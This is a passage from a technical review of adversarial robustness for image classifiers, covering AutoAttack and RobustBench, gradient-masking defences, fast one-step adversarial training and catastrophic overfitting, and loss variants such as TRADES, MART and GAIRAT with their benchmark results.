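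Croce and Hein's version of PGD, called APGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch explores the whole permitted range, and the later, shorter ones refine the best result. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 networks, using the cross-entropy loss throughout. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where extremely large steps worked best.

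The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the scale of the network's scores, which can make PGD fail. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1, the softmax function gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.12. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no label, but the probability of the wrong class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then becomes zero, and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

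They therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3, and it stays −2/3 if all the scores are multiplied by 100. The loss is positive only when the network mislabels the image.

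AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which breaks most of the images that ordinary PGD would break.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It catches networks whose large scores flatten the cross-entropy gradient.
- FAB, which also aims at nine classes but looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
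- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and may query the network 5,000 times per image, so it can succeed where a defence masks its gradients.

The user supplies only the network, the images and the perturbation budget. Every other setting is fixed or adjusts automatically, so a designer cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10 points. The leaderboard now includes a few published defences whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced to almost zero, among them ClusTR, a 2020 method with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. By contrast, when Croce and colleagues compared the attacks that people had tried on Mądry and colleagues' network,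 the best was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best, which was only 0.04 points ahead of the third. Such close agreement suggests that few adversarial examples remain undiscovered.

AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so the objection of Tramèr and colleagues applies to it. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also has to be modified to test a detector. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it a minimum test.

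### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench deals with this weakness mainly by restricting which classifiers may enter. A classifier must meet three conditions.

- Its gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Otherwise only black-box attacks or specially built ones work, and the former are usually weaker while the latter are hard to standardise.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates unreliable, and it leaves open what robust accuracy means when the label varies from run to run.
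- It must not run an optimisation loop at prediction time, since backpropagation through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues accept that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, and they intend to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. Entrants must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network so the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves.

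RobustBench ranks its entries by a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, this figure matches the AutoAttack column for most entries, but MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network, drops from 75.28% to 73.10%. The gap is wider for Stable Neural ODE, a defence that adds an extra block to an existing adversarially trained network. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack, almost five points above the original network's, but only 64.20% on adversarial examples made on the original network, about two points below the original's, so the block had mostly made the network harder to attack directly.

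### k-Winners-Take-All

AutoAttack can give a misleading result even for a classifier that meets all three conditions. One example is k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which replaces the ReLU function with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the largest, making the network's scores jump. k-WTA was designed to produce these jumps so that attackers would have no useful gradient.

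Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of k-WTA models around test images and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A gradient describes only the plateau on which it is computed, so it misses the jumps. At each of 100 attack steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. This attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA from the 50.0% originally reported under attack to 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

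RobustBench lists a different k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121, for which the designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. More than 10 points of the drop came from Square Attack, which needs no gradients and ran after the three gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking and ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy fell to 7.40%, so AutoAttack's result had still been more than double the network's accuracy under the extended attack.

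Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. In 2021 the k-WTA network was the only leaderboard entry with this warning.

### Defences that run a diffusion model at prediction time

Successors to PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean images with diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noisy images back into clean ones. This defence, called diffusion purification, adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Because it combines randomness with a long chain of network evaluations, it conflicts with RobustBench's conditions, and an attack on it can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. An attacker needs many random draws to estimate one gradient, and each draw requires backpropagation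 through the whole chain. If a designer saves computation by using few draws or a rough gradient, the defence will look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues cite adaptive attacks from 2024 that exploited the defence's reliance on randomness.

Randomness can also help an attacker directly. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, a classifier built from generative models, mislabelled unaltered MNIST digits in 5–10% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of error, an attacker who submitted the same digit 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

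New purification methods continue to appear. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a network that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. They found that small adversarial changes make this network rely on the wrong patches, so their defence adjusts the image to reduce this distortion before classification. They report the best results so far on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under their own adaptive attacks. But the adjustment is an optimisation at prediction time, which RobustBench's third condition excludes, and given the history of such defences, the claim needs independent testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a cycle of proposed and broken defences, and names adversarial training as one that remains robust in practice, despite its drawbacks.

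Another proposal takes less computation because it uses a diffusion model only to extract features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image, pass it once through a diffusion model with fixed weights, and train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. The method needs no adversarial training. They reported up to 56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but acknowledged that the best adversarially trained networks do better.

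Their own results contain warning signs. One version had 46% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 33.4% under APGD alone. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under APGD alone, unless the random noise or a different sample of images affected the count. The same version had 81% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, about the same as on clean images, but only 47.5% under the one-step FGSM attack.

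Huang and colleagues attacked this version again, averaging over the random noise, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also tested a similar classifier with the noise held fixed, so that randomness could not interfere with the attack. This classifier resisted very small changes better than an ordinarily trained network, but it would still have needed adversarial training to compete against changes of the usual size.

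## Changing the attack used in training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Many variants keep the min-max objective but use less computation to find the attacked images. A smaller group varies the strength of the attack from image to image or over the course of training.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that ordinary training wastes a gradient. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Their program uses both:

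1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the images.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss. Move every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises it, and return any value that has left the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m turns, then take the next batch.

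With m = 8, eight backward passes give eight attack steps and eight weight updates, whereas 7-step PGD uses the same number of passes for one update. The program divides the number of epochs (passes over the dataset) by m, so the total computation is about the same as in ordinary training. However, each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, so the perturbation always fits a slightly outdated network.

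On CIFAR-10, free training with each batch repeated eight times (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, the network from free training had 46.33% robust accuracy and the PGD-trained one had 45.53%. Free training also did slightly better than PGD training on CIFAR-100. Repeating batches more times lowers clean accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10.

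The saving in computation mattered most for ImageNet, where earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on four processors in about two days and reached 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, free training reached 31.8%, while 2-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long. Using a larger network, ResNet-152, almost closed the gap, but training took 2.4 times as long, which eliminated most of the saving.

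### One step from a random start

FGSM training, which is older and simpler, takes a single step from the unaltered image, so each update needs only two forward and two backward passes. Researchers had dismissed it because the resulting networks failed completely against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why free training succeeds when its steps are so similar. They suspected that its leftover perturbation helped only because it was not zero, so they replaced it with a random one. Their method uses a random start, one large step and the projection, which amounts to PGD training with a single attack step.

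They tested the choices separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small 18-layer residual network (PreActResNet-18) and a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same step from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| The same step from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
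| A step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start made FGSM training effective, although PGD training still did better by more than four points. Because a one-step attack is so weak, Wong and colleagues also tried to prove that the trained networks were robust. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, they proved robustness for 96.8% of test images with a small FGSM-trained network and 96.7% with the same network trained with PGD.

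Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, whereas Mądry and colleagues' program needed more than 80 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up came from using a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs required. With these changes, 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of less than three in a total speed-up of nearly 800. On ImageNet, the fast program took 12 hours and free training took 52, with about the same robustness.

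RobustBench lists the free network, a WRN-34-10, at 41.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the fast network, a PreActResNet-18, at 43.21%. Mądry and colleagues' WRN-34-10 has 44.04%, so free training produces a slightly less robust network than PGD training at the same size, contrary to what the original PGD tests suggested.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training first produces a moderately robust network, which then loses all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The training loss would have improved during the collapse because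 it is computed on FGSM examples.

FGSM tests one point per image, a corner of the permitted box where every colour value has moved by exactly ε. Training can lower the loss at that point without lowering it elsewhere. After the collapse, the loss rises to a peak between the original image and the FGSM image and then falls again, so FGSM's single large step passes over the adversarial examples. PGD takes smaller steps and finds them. Wong and colleagues saw this in the perturbations. On a collapsed network, PGD changed many colour values by much less than ε, whereas on a robust network it changed most of them by the full ε.

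*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, oddly, small perturbations then fool the network more often than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes this effect as a distortion of the decision boundary. The network can hardly recover by itself because the attack no longer produces images that the network misclassifies.

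Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how much the loss surface bends. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

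They then reproduced the failure in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks. Alignment is high in a network with random initial weights, which explains why FGSM training works at first.

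A simple precaution is to run a short PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy under the attack suddenly drops. In Wong and colleagues' test, the FGSM network stopped this way had 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety, because the training images came from the whole permitted box and not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so this variety is unnecessary.

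They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. A colour value that starts at +6/255 and steps up by 10/255 stops at the limit of 8/255, but one that starts at −6/255 reaches only +4/255. With a step of 10/255, the perturbation is about as long on average as one that moves every value by 7/255. The loss is closer to linear over this shorter distance, so FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate. With early stopping in both cases, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

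If so, the random start only moves the problem to larger perturbation budgets. In their experiments, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Free training and 2-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets.

### GradAlign and stronger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients within the budget disagree:

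λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

Here η is random noise within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the loss surface nearly linear, so that one FGSM step finds the worst attack. Training is about three times slower than plain FGSM training because it has to differentiate a quantity that already contains gradients.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
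|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign clearly prevents the collapse at 16/255. It is harder to justify at the usual perturbation budget, because 2-step PGD was slightly more robust and needs only 50% more passes than FGSM. On RobustBench, the GradAlign network has 43.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.7 points higher than Wong and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

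de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided the collapse without a penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to each colour value, takes an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image, and does not return the result to the budget. At 8/255, a training image may therefore differ from the original by as much as 24/255. The cost is the same as for FGSM training, and the robustness matched or exceeded GradAlign's.

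N-FGSM needs both the stronger noise and the absence of clipping. If the program clips the result, strong noise uses up the budget and leaves little of the FGSM step. If the noise is too weak for the step size, the network collapses. With noise of ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. N-FGSM's perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM, so its success is also evidence against the idea that short perturbations prevent the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, much as GradAlign does, but they did not establish exactly why. Ten-step PGD still did better than N-FGSM, and its lead grew with the budget.

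Results on ImageNet are less consistent. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed to 0.1% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, while plain FGSM training reached 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

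### Adapting the step to the loss surface

A fixed step size suits some images better than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by the size of their gradients and trained a network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) presented SORA, a method that sets the attack's step from an estimate of the curvature of the loss. On a collapsed network trained at 8/255, they found that FGSM accuracy dropped sharply for perturbations of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted particular sizes of perturbation.

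The estimate reuses the trick from free training. One-step training already computes a gradient g at the starting point, and the backward pass for the weight update can supply a second gradient g′ at the attacked image. Along the attack direction sign(g), the slope of the loss is ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute gradient values) at the start and sign(g)·g′ at the end. Let v be the second slope divided by the first. If v is 1, the loss is still rising as fast as before and a longer step is safe. If v is 0.5, the slope has halved, and on a quadratic surface the loss would peak at twice the distance. SORA therefore uses the step

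α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v))

with α₀ = 0.02, α_max = 2ε and a running average of v over past batches. At ε = 8/255, v = 0.9 gives the maximum of 16/255, v = 0.5 gives about 10/255, and v = 0 about 5/255. The program starts from random noise and draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each colour value.

A related measure, the cosine between the two gradients, gives early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

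Teymourian and colleagues tested the methods with the same settings on every dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54% and N-FGSM's was 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 18.56% and 15.52%, and SORA's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. Fixed settings favour a method that adjusts itself, but a search found no settings for the older methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

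Removing the adaptive step cut PathMNIST accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each colour value lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is weak support for the claim that varied perturbations are essential. Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differs by about ten points on this dataset, so the PGD figures probably overstate the robustness of all versions. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step for nearly all of training, so adaptation contributes little there.

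### Varying the strength of the attack

A network trained against a strong attack from the start can end up giving every image the same label. To avoid this on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the attack's budget gradually from zero over the first five epochs.

In de Jorge and colleagues' tests at 8/255, training with a larger budget raised GradAlign's robust accuracy from 48.14% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.29%. FGSM with a random start collapsed when trained with a budget of 12/255.

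Other methods change the attack for each image. Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops PGD soon after the network mislabels the image, so training uses examples just across the decision boundary instead of the most damaging ones. *LAS-AT* (2022) trains a second network to choose the attack's settings for each image. *MMA Training* (2020) sets each image's budget by its distance from the decision boundary. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) instead increases the budget as training proceeds.

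RobustBench lists robust accuracies on a WRN-34-10 of 53.51% for friendly adversarial training, 56.26% for LAS-AT and 58.04% for the growing-budget method. The MMA network, a smaller WRN-28-4, has 41.44%. The first three are far above Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, but much of that lead has causes other than the attack. Also on a WRN-34-10, TRADES, which changes the loss, reaches 53.08% at a marginally smaller budget, and adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, reaches 56.17%. Friendly adversarial training is less than half a point ahead of TRADES, and LAS-AT is 0.09 points ahead of weight perturbation. Even these small differences may not come from the attack, because the leaderboard compares complete training programs.

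## Changing the loss

Most of the methods in the previous section change how the training program finds attacked images and keep plain cross-entropy as the loss. That loss depends only on the probability of the correct class under attack. Other variants change what the network is trained to do by adding a second term to the loss or weighting some images more heavily.

### TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already mislabel the unaltered image, or it may label the image correctly but lose it to a permitted change that crosses the decision boundary. The first kind of failure is natural error and the second is boundary error. No image can fail in both ways, so

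robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% of attacked ones. The difference, its boundary error, was 41.5 percentage points, more than three times its natural error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built the TRADES loss on this sum. Both errors are counts of images, and a count gives no useful gradient, so the TRADES loss uses a smooth upper bound on each. The bound for natural error is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image.

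For boundary error, they started with a two-class classifier whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. A change from x to x′ crosses the boundary when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative. They applied a loss function to this product and took the maximum over all permitted changes. The loss is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative, so the average of this maximum over the images is at least the boundary error.

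With more than two classes, the usual form of the loss compares the two sets of probabilities through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = CE(f(x), y) + β · max_(δ∈S) KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is now the network's probabilities, and β weights the second term. The divergence is zero when the predictions for the clean and attacked images are identical and grows as they differ more. Only the first term uses the correct label y, so the second can also be computed on unlabeled images.

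Zhang and colleagues proved their bound for two classes and showed that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution of images. They described the extension to many classes as a heuristic.

With the new loss, PGD searches for the change to the image that raises the divergence most, regardless of the correct label. It cannot start at the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

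Take a two-class example in which the network gives the clean image probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the attacked image (0.6, 0.4), with the first class correct. The divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

The clean cross-entropy is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so at β = 5 the TRADES loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226 ≈ 1.24. Plain PGD training would give −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The model classifies both the clean and the adversarial image correctly, but the TRADES loss is high because the attack changed the predicted probabilities a lot.

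### What raising β does

The network can lower the divergence by becoming more confident on the attacked image or less confident on the clean one, and the gradient pushes it to do both. In the example, the divergence pulls the correct class's score up on the attacked image with a strength of 0.30 and down on the clean image with a strength of 0.16. At β = 5, the downward pull on the clean score is 0.81, while the clean cross-entropy pulls it up with a strength of only 0.10. The net pull is toward lower confidence on this clean image when β is above about 0.6.

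Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

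They also constructed an extreme case, in which each image is a single number between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches at every multiple of ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on clean images, but every number lies within ε of a switch, so the attacker always succeeds. A classifier that gives every number the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. A very small β favours the first classifier, and a very large β favours the second.

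### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Zhang and colleagues used TRADES with β = 6 to train a WRN-34-10 that had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. A 1,000-step attack lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy only to 56.43%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the labels that the networks output. Attackers had to make changes 11% larger on average to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up.

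AutoAttack reduces the network's robust accuracy to 53.08%, which is still nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network. Much of this lead has little to do with the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* cites evidence that plain PGD training, stopped at the right epoch, matches almost all the earlier improvements, including TRADES. The TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after lowering the learning rate. Compared with a later PGD program, it uses weaker weight decay, a different random start and a different batch normalisation setting during the attack.

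In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a WRN-34-10 with several methods, using each method's published settings and a later version of PGD training than Mądry and colleagues'. PGD training reached 51.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and TRADES reached 53.40%. This 1.7-point lead is probably closer to what the loss contributes, though other settings still differed.

The second term in the loss only helps if it measures the model's behavior under a strong attack, so the choice of term matters more than this small lead suggests. When Zhang and colleagues penalized the difference between the predictions on a clean image and a randomly perturbed one, robust accuracy was 0.15%. Penalizing the gradient of the loss gave 0%.

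### The improved Kullback–Leibler loss

The gradients on the clean and attacked scores come from different parts of the divergence. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that training with the KL divergence is equivalent to training with a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy whose labels are the clean probabilities. The two losses have different values but the same gradients.

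Let m and n be the clean and attacked scores, and p and q the corresponding probabilities. The gradients of KL(p ‖ q) are

- for clean score j: Σₖ pⱼpₖ · [ (mⱼ − mₖ) − (nⱼ − nₖ) ]
- for attacked score j: qⱼ − pⱼ

The first is the gradient of a squared error between the score differences, with weights pⱼpₖ, and the second is the gradient of the cross-entropy. In the TRADES example, the correct class leads by 2.20 on the clean image and by 0.41 on the attacked one. The gap between these leads is 1.79 and the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the pull on the clean score is 1.79 × 0.09 = 0.16.

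Cui and colleagues made two changes. The first lets the squared error adjust the attacked scores as well as the clean ones. In the ordinary divergence, it adjusts only the clean scores, so it has no effect when the clean prediction comes from a fixed second network.

They also changed the weights pⱼpₖ, which originally depended on the prediction for a single image. For a clean prediction of (0.99, 0.01), the weight is about 0.01, so the squared error adds almost nothing to the loss. If the prediction is wrong, the weights emphasise the wrong pairs of classes. They replaced the probabilities in the weights with averages over all images of the same class, which are less sensitive to one unusual image.

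In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, the improved loss raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.15% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.62% to 85.31%, so the gain did not come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, the balance that β controls.

### Local linearization

The gradient penalty in Zhang and colleagues' tests probably failed because a small gradient at the clean image does not stop the loss from rising steeply a short distance away. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) adds a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight slope:

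γ(ε, x) = max_(δ∈S) | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

Here ℓ is the loss and δ·∇ℓ(x) is the rise that the gradient predicts for the change δ. If the loss at the clean image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.1 and the actual loss after the change is 0.9, the error is 0.6. The quantity γ is the largest such error within the budget. For every permitted change,

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

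An attacker can therefore raise the loss only if the gradient predicts a rise or the loss surface bends. Local linearization penalises both during training. It still needs an attack, but one that searches for the change where the linear prediction is most wrong, rather than the one with the highest loss. Even without this penalty, networks trained against stronger attacks had a lower γ, which suggests that PGD training itself straightens the loss surface.

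*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* later used the same kind of error as a penalty in one-step training, to prevent catastrophic overfitting. This penalty compares the predicted loss with the actual loss, whereas GradAlign compares the directions of two gradients.

### MART and GAIRAT

TRADES penalises a changed prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Suppose the network gives a clean image probabilities of (0.4, 0.6) and the attacked version (0.3, 0.7), with the first class correct. Both predictions are wrong, but the divergence between them is only 0.023.

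Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, argued that such images need separate treatment. Strictly speaking, an adversarial example turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the definition does not cover an image that the network already mislabels. Their method, MART, uses the loss

L = BCE(f(x + δ), y) + γ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

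where p_y(x) is the clean probability of the correct class and γ is now a constant weight. BCE is a boosted cross-entropy, which also penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. With γ = 6, the value in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the divergence has a weight of 0.6 when the clean probability is 0.9, and 4.8 when it is 0.2. MART therefore concentrates the consistency penalty on images that the network gets wrong or barely right. Unlike TRADES, it has no separate loss on clean images.

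*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, instead gives more weight to images closer to the decision boundary. The paper argues that even large networks have too little capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should focus on those near the boundary, which are easiest to attack. As evidence, it reports that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 barely approached zero error on attacked training images in 100 epochs. The argument is weaker for wide networks, since Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet had fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly.

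Nobody can easily compute the distance to the boundary in a deep network, so GAIRAT approximates it by the number of PGD steps κ for which the image keeps its correct label. With K attack steps in total, the weight is

w = [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ] / 2

The program divides the weights by their sum over the batch and multiplies each image's cross-entropy under attack by the result. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image misclassified before the attack starts has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 for an image that withstands three steps, 0.02 for seven, and about 0.00005 for all ten. As λ increases, the weights become more equal and the method approaches PGD training. In the first epochs, all weights are 1 because the decision boundary is not yet meaningful.

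GAIRAT uses extra weights even though ordinary cross-entropy already gives larger gradients to images that the network finds hard. The paper argues that adversarial training teaches the network to prevent high losses under attack, which makes the loss a poor measure of how close an image is to the boundary.

### Why reweighting looked stronger under PGD

In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the ranking depends strongly on the attack. The C&W column gives results for Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes instead of using cross-entropy.

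| Training method (WRN-34-10) | 20-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.08% | 53.91% | 51.69% |
| TRADES | 56.10% | 53.87% | 53.40% |
| MART | 58.56% | 54.58% | 51.10% |
| GAIRAT | 59.54% | 45.57% | 40.30% |

GAIRAT is best under PGD and worst under AutoAttack, where it is more than 11 points behind plain PGD training. MART loses 7.5 points between the two attacks and is also slightly behind PGD training under AutoAttack. TRADES loses only 2.7 points. Most of GAIRAT's drop already appears under C&W, so the cross-entropy loss in the PGD attack is probably the main problem.

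Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, confirmed this with a small change to PGD, multiplying the network's scores by 10 before the softmax while computing the attack. GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change made the attack weaker against a network from plain PGD training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Ordinary PGD with 200 small steps had barely affected GAIRAT, so a longer attack would not have exposed the weakness.

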